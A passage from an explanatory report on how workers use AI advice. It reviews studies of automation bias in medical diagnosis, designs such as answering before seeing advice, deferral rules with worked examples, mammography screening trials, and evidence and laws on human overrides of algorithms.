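| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, did much better than the others but still got most of the mammograms wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow suggestions that were too high. On Dratsch and colleagues' measure of this bias, they scored 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the very experienced.

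The radiologists also sped up during the session, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal. They may have been checking less, but practice with the software would also have made them faster.

The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level can be misled, but poor evidence of how often this happens in a clinic. It used no real AI system, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings. The error rate of 30% in the last 40 cases was far higher than in systems in clinical use. It is hard to say which way this distorts the result. Radiologists who kept seeing errors might have become more suspicious than they would be at work, where errors are rare.

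No radiologist read the mammograms without suggestions, so the gap of up to 60 percentage points between the two columns combines the harm from wrong advice with the help that correct advice gave on the other mammograms. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read anyway.

### Separating the help from the harm

Unlike the mammography experiment, an experiment on ear infections also tested participants without AI advice. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 people in Sweden, 181 of them doctors working or training in general practice and 78 of them medical students. The participants had 30 seconds to decide whether each eardrum was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind it. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, this time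 with probabilities from a fictitious AI. The correct diagnosis had the highest probability for 18 photographs, and a wrong one did for the other three.

| | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18 photographs with right advice | 67% | 83% |
| 3 photographs with wrong advice | 41% | 25% |
| All 21 photographs | 64% | 75% |

With the AI, participants were 58 points less accurate on the photographs with wrong advice than on the others, a gap about as wide as the one among the radiologists. But 26 points of that gap existed before they saw any advice. The advice raised accuracy by 16 points when it was right and lowered it by 16 when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose because most of the advice was right.

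Participants were not good at telling correct AI suggestions from incorrect ones. Hedman and colleagues examined cases where only one of the participant's first answer and the AI's suggestion was correct. Participants who were wrong at first switched to the right answer in 784 of 1,530 cases (51%), while those who were right at first ended up with a wrong answer in 174 of 322 cases (54%). Some of these changes were unrelated to the AI's suggestion, since participants also abandoned about 9% of their correct answers when the AI agreed with them.

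Experience gave only limited protection against wrong advice. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the AI misled less experienced doctors more often. But on the three photographs with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of practice and from 35% to 17% among medical students. The doctors kept a larger share of their correct answers, but they lost 20 percentage points, compared with 18 for the students.

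The findings on wrong advice come from only three photographs, and a second look at the same pictures could by itself have changed some answers. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a similar result from a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which correct advice greatly improved decisions and wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level.

### Physicians with language models

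Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, give advice as fluent text. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians would change their decisions after reading such advice. Fifty US physicians watched a video of a patient with symptoms that might come from the heart, then answered four questions about the patient's care. After each answer, they either read a prepared response from GPT-4 or questioned the model themselves, and could then revise their answer.

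Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man as the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. Much of the gain came from the first question. Only 12% had correctly chosen to send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% had chosen an urgent stress test within two or three days.

The trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without the model, and it tested only one case, in which the advice was good. Goh and colleagues report that when they gave ChatGPT the same case in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. Showing physicians that response would have reinforced the mistake most of them had made.

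*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which some physicians were given deliberately wrong advice. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases with wrong advice, the loss would be about 28 points per affected case.

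All the physicians had the training, so the trial shows only that training did not make them immune. The trial also had no group working without AI. The weakness extends to advice attributed to people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial that changed the form of the advice. In it, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic-light rating generated by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4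 to 13.9).

The traffic light was probably the more useful addition, because a general accuracy figure does not show which recommendations are wrong, but the trial did not test the two separately. The benefit may also be smaller in practice, because other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has planted but miss one that language models tend to share.

### Advice that is easy to check

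The strongest evidence that advice helps comes from screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard mammogram reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and had 44% less reading to do. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings was no worse. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients when software pointed out possible growths during the examination, compared with 40.4% without it.

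Results for open-ended diagnosis are weaker. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians who had GPT-4 with physicians who had only their usual resources. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Sánchez suggests that the form of the advice explains the contrast. A mark on an image points the doctor to a spot she can check by looking. A diagnosis written in confident prose is a finished conclusion, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as making one herself. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the nurse's case too. The advice "Ask whether he is short of breath" would be easier for her to use well than "low urgency".

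### Judgement first, advice second

Designers can get workers to think for themselves in several ways, which differ in what the worker sees and in how much they have been tested with professionals.

| Design | What the worker sees | Who took part in the studies discussed here |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | The case alone, then the advice once she has recorded an answer | Veterinary radiologists, emergency doctors and other physicians; lay people |
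| Advice on request | The case and a button that reveals the advice | Lay people; physicians could also choose whether to consult a model |
| Forced pause | The case alone for a fixed time, then the advice | Lay people |
| Written reason | The case, the advice and a box she must fill in | No direct test with professionals |
| Advice only on disagreement | The case alone, then the advice if it contradicts her answer | Mostly simulations and past screening data |
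| Fewer alerts | Only the outputs above a stricter threshold | Indirect evidence from screening readers |

The veterinary study by Fogliato and colleagues most directly compares showing AI advice before and after people make their own judgement. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays and judged which of 33 findings were present. One group saw the AI's predictions from the start. The other had to record provisional answers, press a button to reveal the predictions, and then revise if they wished.

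Answering before seeing the AI's prediction made the radiologists less likely to agree with it, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, the group that saw its predictions from the start did only marginally better than the group that answered first, because it also followed wrong predictions. The order made very little difference for findings that could threaten the animal's life.

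Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice took no longer, but they found the AI less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer seems to make people less inclined to question it, so a designer who wants disagreement to trigger a second look would have to build that step in.

But people do sometimes change their first answer. The physicians in the chest-pain trial did, and so did emergency doctors in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026). In this online simulation, 231 doctors in Türkiye looked at 20 chest X-rays and said whether they suspected air around the lung, which can cause it to collapse. They then saw the AI's markings and said whether they would order a CT scan. Doctors had missed a subtle problem in 339 cases, and in 211 of these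 (62%) they decided on a scan after seeing the AI's mark.

Ordering a scan may have been easier than changing a diagnosis, because a doctor can do it without admitting that she was wrong. The AI in this simulation was never wrong, so the result does not show whether answering first protects anyone from bad advice. In addition, about 30% of the doctors' paired answers were inconsistent, for instance when a doctor said that the AI had made her drop a scan she had not planned.

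Evidence from lay participants on answering before seeing advice is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite one experiment in which answering first produced marginal gains and another in which it made no detectable difference. A hospital's choice should depend on whether it is more concerned about staff ignoring good advice or following bad advice. Making staff commit to an answer first could worsen the first problem where it already exists, but it is an easy remedy for the second and leaves a record of what they would have decided alone.

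### Advice on request, pauses and written reasons

A cognitive forcing function, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, interrupts a quick, habitual decision and makes a person think it through. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these functions on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them.

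In one experiment, one group saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. A second group answered before seeing it and could then revise their answer. A third waited 30 seconds for it while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Taken together, the three forcing designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

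Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who don't, so a hospital that relied on them might protect some staff better than others. If a design added a 30-second pause to each call, a nurse who takes 80 calls in a shift would lose 40 minutes, unless she could use the pauses to question the caller.

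Replacing ingredients in a meal is very different from diagnosing a patient, and the limited evidence from physicians suggests caution. The physicians in Pakistan received advice on request. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of them chose to consult the model, and its errors still harmed their diagnoses. Providing advice on request lets workers think first but does not require them to.

More recent work on forcing functions is also less encouraging. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions may have made automation bias worse. It describes one study that tried to protect people from a language model's false statements by making them read, highlight or formulate something themselves first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies forcing functions to writing with AI, warns that too much disruption can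 increase mental load and reduce performance or trust.

A pause also helps only if the person knows enough to work out the answer. For example, a 30-second pause will not help a nurse connect jaw pain to a heart attack if they never learned that one can cause the other. Sánchez cites research in which knowledge gaps contributed to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking did, and in which training people to avoid bias had inconsistent results.

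Requiring a written reason might work better than a pause, because it is harder to write a reason without thinking about the case. Sánchez cites a proposal that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason other than that the system produced it. The reason must be compulsory for both choices, because if only rejections required one, agreeing would be quicker. To save time, a hospital could ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, provided staff don't know in advance which ones.

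### Advice only when the system disagrees

The system could also let the worker decide first and show her its output only if it differs from her decision. The output then cannot influence her initial decision, and she is not interrupted when the two match.

Advice is less reliable when people see it only in cases where it disagrees with them. Suppose a radiologist makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90% right, while the AI gets 95% right and their errors are independent. They disagree in 140 cases, of which the AI is right in 95 and the radiologist in 45. The AI is therefore 95% accurate overall but only 68% accurate in the cases where she sees its advice. If she always follows that advice, she makes 50 errors instead of 100. To do better, she has to tell in which disagreements she is right. In another 5 cases both are wrong, so she gets no warning. That number would be higher if the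 same cases tended to be hard for both.

The closest real arrangement is in breast screening. In Britain two people read each mammogram, and researchers have tested AI in place of the second reader. The trade report *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* describes an analysis of past scans from five screening services, in which using AI as the second reader raised detection from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women. Because the analysis used past scans, the figures are weak evidence of how a radiologist would respond to being contradicted.

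*Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* tried to simulate how readers respond to AI advice. Automation bias improved results with a single reader but worsened them with several. This is probably because a single reader benefits from following an accurate AI, whereas a second reader is useful for making different mistakes from the first. When both readers are influenced by the same AI, they start to make the same mistakes, and the second reading adds less.

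Over time, a worker may also come to rely on the system to warn her when she is wrong, and so make her first judgement carelessly. That judgement would then lose the independence that the design is meant to protect.

### Fewer alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying proper attention to alerts after too many needless ones. Sepsis warnings show how easily this can arise. Sánchez reports that hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. A stricter threshold would have reduced the false alerts but missed even more patients, so changing the threshold would not have been enough without better predictions.

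Alerts take time even when staff handle them well. In the British eye-tracking study, readers took a median of 25 seconds on a case with no marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. At that rate, a reader with 200 heavily marked cases would need an extra half hour.

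Yet false marks did little harm to these readers' accuracy. For healthy women whose scans the AI wrongly marked, they correctly gave the all-clear in 39% of readings with the AI, compared with 21% without it. The serious harm came from cancers the AI left unmarked. The researchers therefore advise developers to set thresholds that minimise missed cancers without increasing the number of marks.

Neither the sepsis evaluation nor the eye-tracking study tested what happens when an employer cuts the number of alerts, and the right number will differ between jobs. A screening reader is already looking at the image and can dismiss a false mark in seconds. A ward nurse may have to leave one patient to check on another, so each false alert disrupts her work more, and she has more reason to start ignoring alerts.

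## Dividing decisions between the system and the worker

The worker still has to decide every case, no matter how a designer times or words the advice. An employer can also let the software decide some cases alone, so that people spend their time on the rest.

### Possible divisions

On the telephone advice line, the nurse decides about every caller and uses the urgency score only as advice. This takes the most staff time, but it lets her use what she hears on any call.

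Alternatively, the software could book routine appointments when it is confident and pass the other callers to the nurse. This is deferral, a rule by which the system leaves a case to a person instead of deciding or recommending. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives an example from clinical trials, where software processes reports of non-serious side effects but leaves to a person any report that it cannot interpret or that might involve a serious side effect.

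The software could also check the nurse's decision after she has made it. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, tested this in breast screening. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, then an AI system acted as an extra reader that could send a case back for another human review. The extra step found between 0.7 and 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. It saves no labour, because people do all their previous work and also review the cases the AI sends back.

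Finally, a law or an employer can reserve certain decisions for people, however accurate the software is. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) describes an Illinois bill that lists nursing tasks AI may not perform. Triage is one of them, so the bill would bar the advice line from letting software sort callers by itself.

Each of these divisions needs a default for when nobody acts. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report that algorithms price most products at the online retailer Zalando. Managers supervise from outside the loop, and a price stands unless a manager overrides it. A default can also favour the system when a person takes part in every case. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* includes a study in which radiologists had to recall any woman in the top 1% of AI risk scores unless they saw an obvious false alarm.

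### When to defer

A system should defer a case when the person's expected error plus the cost of her time is below the system's expected error. In symbols, it should defer when

h × c + t < s × c

Here s is the probability that the system gets the case wrong, h is the probability that the person does, c is the harm a mistake causes, and t is the value of the person's time, in the same units as c. If some mistakes are worse than others (missing a heart attack is worse than sending a needless ambulance), each side becomes a sum over the possible mistakes.

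Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases. It errs in 60 of the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest and in 40 of the other 800. A person errs in 15% of any group of cases.

| Who decides | Errors in the 200 least certain cases | Errors in the other 800 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Person alone | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| System defers the 200 cases to the person | 30 | 40 | 70 |
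| System defers, but the person follows its answer | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The person is worse than the system overall, but giving her the right 200 cases removes 30 errors. At five minutes per case, she works for almost 17 hours, or about 33 minutes for each error she prevents. Whether that is worth it depends on the error. Half an hour is little time to prevent a missed heart attack, but a lot to prevent an appointment from being booked a day too early.

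The last row shows that the gain disappears if the person sees the system's answer on the deferred cases and simply follows it. The total returns to 100, and she has spent 17 hours for no benefit. If she follows it in a random half of those cases, the total is 85. A system that defers should therefore hide its answer at least until she has recorded hers.

The example also assumes that the cases the system finds hard are no harder for her than the rest. This is often false, since a blurred X-ray is difficult for both to read. If she erred in 25% of the deferred cases, she would make 50 errors there and the total would be 90. At 30% she would do no better than the system, and the employer would be paying for her time without reducing the number of errors.

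### Learning the rule from data

An employer has to estimate s and h. In the simplest method, the system defers to the worker whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, which the developer finds as follows.

1. Collect past cases with the system's answer, its confidence, a person's answer and what turned out to be correct. The person must have answered without seeing the system's answer.
2. Sort the cases by the system's confidence and divide them into bands.
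3. Compare the system's errors with the person's in each band, and add the cost of the person's time.
4. Set the threshold where the comparison changes sign, then check it on cases that played no part in setting it.

Past the threshold, deferring more cases to people makes the results worse. Suppose that in the example the system makes 20 errors in the next 200 least-confident cases and 20 in the remaining 600. Deferring those 200 as well would replace the system's 20 errors with 30 of the person's, raising total errors from 70 to 80.

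A more elaborate method trains a second model to predict, for each case, whether the system or the person is more likely to be wrong. It might learn that nurses do better than the software with small children but worse with drug interactions. The software's confidence alone would not show this. Developers can also train both models together, so that the system specialises in the cases it will decide itself. Researchers call these methods learning to defer. They need many cases decided by people, who should be the same people who will do the job, because another team may have different strengths.

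Organisations often choose the threshold to achieve a certain workload. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish simulation by Dahlblom and colleagues in which the AI declared mammograms normal up to a score that the researchers had chosen to exclude about half of all examinations. A workload target is easy to plan around, but setting one does not require comparing the system's errors with the worker's.

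A rule can also go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran at 12 British sites without affecting care, its scores were distributed differently from those in the earlier data, and it needed a new threshold. Workers' performance can change too. A nurse who used to take all calls and now gets only the difficult ones may become better at them with practice, or worse because she is tired and has forgotten what an ordinary call sounds like.

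No threshold catches a system's confident mistakes. In the example, 40 errors remain among the 800 cases that no person sees. A worker's private information might have exposed some of these errors, but the system cannot defer on the basis of a fact it doesn't have. An employer can reduce such errors by letting workers take over a case the system has not deferred, for instance when a receptionist notices that a caller is gasping. But this only works if someone is in contact with the case.

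### Mammograms in Sweden and Germany

Breast screening offers the best evidence on dividing work this way. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. One radiologist read about 90% of the examinations in the AI group, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The software therefore determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but radiologists still looked at every image and made the diagnosis.

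Using a single reader for some women saves reading time but could miss cancers that a second reader would catch. The trial's final results, published in January 2026, address this. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result.

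AusDoc's headline overstates the result. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did so. The higher share of cancers found in the AI group is firmer evidence of a benefit. That share was higher for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, some of which would never have caused harm, so the gain did not come simply from finding more harmless disease. The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from dividing the work, because the radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the images.

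The German PRAIM study came closer to a full deferral rule. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 460,000 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use an AI system. The system scored each examination from 0 to 1 and applied two thresholds, which the developers had calibrated on past German screening data. It tagged the least suspicious examinations, almost 60% of the total, as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it alerted the radiologist only after she had judged the images normal. It showed no tag or alert for the examinations in between.

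Screening with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and radiologists recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. Part of the gain came from the alerts. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds in 1,077 cases, including 204 women who had breast cancer.

More than half of the additional cancers were in-situ cancers, whose rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance. PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal with the AI software and then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and several alternative analyses gave similar results. Some of the team work for Vara, which sells the system.

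In PRAIM, radiologists still read the examinations the AI tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if they had not. The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the AI group would still have had a detection rate 16.7% higher than the comparison group. However, radiologists would have missed 20 cancers that they found among 154,891 women whose examinations the AI had tagged as normal.

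The deferral rule makes explicit the choice between having radiologists read these examinations and using their time elsewhere. The examinations took an average of 39 seconds to read, so reading each one once takes nearly 1,700 hours, or about 84 hours per cancer found. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 of these women, nearly all of whom were healthy. A screening service short of radiologists might find more cancers by spending those hours elsewhere, but it could then miss the cancers of the 20 women found here, and data alone cannot settle how to weigh that harm.

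The AI probably missed more than 20 cancers. The radiologists could see the tag, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 on those without a tag or alert. If the tag made them careless, they would have missed some of the same cancers as the AI, and those would be found only later. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years to learn more about such cases.

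Results elsewhere depend on local settings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that screening with AI in Denmark's programme raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and cut recalls by about a fifth. In a Spanish programme, recalls rose by 13%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review that covers both, attributes such differences to where a programme sets its threshold and how it resolves disagreements. It does not average the workload savings across studies, because each operator's choice of threshold determines its saving.

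### Evidence that people make things worse

Deferral helps only if people are better than the system on some cases. A good deal of evidence suggests that results often get worse when designers go further, as many want to, and let people override the system wherever they see fit.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues express the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

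| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People performed better with an AI's advice than without it, but on average the pair performed worse than the better of the two alone. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. So where the AI was better than the person, people mostly lowered performance when they departed from its advice.

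Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. People alone were 81% accurate at classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was 73% accurate, and the two together were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, giving people the final decision works best on tasks they already do well without the AI.

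The meta-analysis provides little evidence on deferral itself. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and to the AI in advance. In those, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the task helps. This comparison is also somewhat harsh, because an employer has to choose between the person and the AI before seeing the results. The results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

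The experiments also predate current AI. Systems have since overtaken people at more tasks, so based on these findings, giving a person the final decision is now more likely to reduce accuracy.

Field studies of overrides support the same conclusion. In *Discretion in Hiring*, first circulated in 2015, Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whom they liked. Turnover was the firms' main problem, since the median worker stayed only 99 days. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

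Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired, say, a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. If managers made exceptions only when they had information the test did not capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers, but their hires left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues also checked whether these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity, and found no sign of it in the firms that recorded output per hour.

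This was not an experiment, and the firms' records did not include job offers. If an office is an unpleasant place to work, green applicants may turn it down and the people it hires may leave quickly. Its manager would then appear to have made bad overrides, even if the manager had made none. Hoffman and colleagues ran several analyses to limit this problem.

An experiment at a car parts retailer avoids some of these difficulties. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested the effect of letting merchants override the retailer's decision software. The merchants' overrides significantly reduced profits.

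In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined bail judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the overrides were no better than chance.

People may override software badly partly because they judge it more harshly than they judge each other. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for France's data protection authority, describes experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants who saw an algorithm make mistakes then preferred human forecasts, even though the human forecasts were wrong up to twice as often. Overrides can also be unfair. In a laboratory experiment based on an American reoffending score, participants did worse than the score alone and added to its bias against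 some groups.

More recent evidence from British breast screening is less one-sided. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms from about 45,600 women and replaced the second human reader with an AI system made by Google, which employs some of the researchers. Pairs of human readers then decided the cases that each centre's rules sent to arbitration. These readers knew which women had gone to arbitration but not what had happened to them since.

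The arbitrators overruled about 3,900 recalls that the AI or the first reader had proposed for women without cancer. Without arbitration, the service would have recalled almost 12% of healthy women instead of about 3%. But the arbitrators also overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who did have cancer. Doctors had originally found 13 of these cancers at that screening, 28 in the three years before the next one, and 52 at the next one. Arbitration reduced the share of later-surfacing cancers that the arrangement with AI caught from about a third to less than a tenth, only slightly more than two human readers and their arbitrators caught.

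Some of these overrides were more reasonable than they look. Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and for 36 of them the AI had not marked it correctly. An arbitrator who saw a mark on healthy tissue had good reason to reject it. For another 24 women, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still rejected the mark, perhaps because the cancer was too faint for them to recognise.

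### What the averages leave out

These findings are evidence against giving every worker unlimited power to override the system in the hope of improving accuracy. They are weaker evidence for abolishing overrides, because some workers may override well even if the average worker does not. In the bail study, the remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use more of the relevant private information and to react less strongly to striking events.

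Suppose ten judges each override an algorithm's yes-or-no recommendation 100 times. Nine of them are right in 45 of their overrides, and the tenth is right in 65. Together they make 530 errors in these 1,000 cases. If the court banned overrides, the algorithm would make 470. If only the tenth judge could override, there would be 440 errors.

To do this, the court has to identify the one judge in ten who overrides well, and it can't do that from a short record. A judge whose overrides have a 50% chance of being right will still get at least 13 of 20 right about 13% of the time. Among ten judges, one or two could easily look skilled by luck. Employers therefore need long records, which workers who rarely override may never build up.

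It may be easier to find the kinds of cases that people handle well. Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants did worse than the software on mature and declining products but better on products whose sales were still growing. This is probably because new products have little sales history for software to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars are becoming popular. The retailer could use a deferral rule based on product age, leaving growing products to the merchants and the others to the software.

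The evidence is also weak because people often see outcomes for only some choices. A court learns whether a defendant commits a crime on bail only if the judge releases him. If she detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether she or the algorithm was right. Angelova and colleagues developed methods to deal with this, but an employer who just compares override records with results does not correct for it. A firm never learns how long its rejected applicants would have stayed. PRAIM has a similar gap, because radiologists rejected 1,156 of the AI's alerts and most of the women whose scans were flagged in those alerts had no further tests.

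The missing outcomes can mislead in either direction. A manager who hires only the most impressive red applicants may see them do well and conclude that the test is useless, though those she rejected might have quit within a week. A cautious judge may look accurate because no one can observe what the people she detained by mistake would have done if released.

Authority also has purposes besides accuracy. A person who can stop a system protects against rare disasters that hardly affect its average performance. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing algorithms that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of other products for a penny. The penny prices cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Anybody looking at the prices would have noticed the errors. An employer could keep this protection while restricting routine overrides, for instance by letting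 staff stop any price outside a plausible range.

People may also want a human to decide about them for reasons unrelated to error rates. A worker facing dismissal wants to explain herself to someone who can be persuaded and who will have to answer for the decision. Those who defend human authority on these grounds should accept that it may make decisions somewhat less accurate. Their argument also holds only if the manager listens to the worker rather than signing whatever the software proposes.

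### Decisions reserved to people

A deferral rule sends a case to a person when the system is uncertain. Laws that reserve decisions for people are usually based on what is at stake instead. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend that organisations do something similar and let the risk of a decision determine how closely people are involved. The two criteria can conflict. If software is 99% certain that a courier broke the rules, a deferral rule may let it dismiss him, but a law that reserves dismissals for people would not.

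American states have begun to write such reservations into law. Khan describes a 2025 Texas law that prohibits the use of algorithms to deny healthcare benefits, and a 2026 Washington law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny them. Under the Washington law, software may still approve claims alone, so physicians spend their review time on the decisions that could leave a patient without treatment, while the insurer bears the cost of mistaken approvals.

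Other laws require much less. A 2025 Virginia law requires only that AI not make critical criminal justice decisions without some kind of human involvement. Khan warns that even a cursory review can become an escape clause for businesses.

As Barot explains, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, unless that person has consented, a contract requires the decision or a law expressly allows it. French law goes further for the courts and rules out judicial decisions based on automated processing.

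In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which the division between system and worker was mainly formal. The German company SCHUFA supplied banks with credit scores, and a bank employee formally decided on each loan. According to Barot, the employees systematically relied on the score, so the court treated the score itself as the automated decision. The employees, like the worker in the arithmetic who follows the system on every deferred case, spent time on the process without changing its results.

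A California bill, as Khan described it in August 2026, is meant to prevent this for decisions about workers. Employers could use an algorithm's recommendation only as an aid in deciding whether to hire, promote or dismiss someone, and the human reviewer would have to gather her own evidence about the worker. This would take longer than agreeing with a recommendation, but like the call screeners in Allegheny County, she would have facts from a source other than the score.

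## What makes the power to override usable

Reserving a decision for a person achieves little if she can't realistically disagree with the software. A worker has formal permission to override when a policy, contract or law states that she may depart from the output. That permission is usable only if she could act on it in the case in front of her, during an ordinary shift, without more effort or risk than a reasonable person would accept. Sometimes the software gives her no way to override it. More often it does, but too little time, a manager's target or fear of the consequences stops her.

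### When nobody on site can change the output

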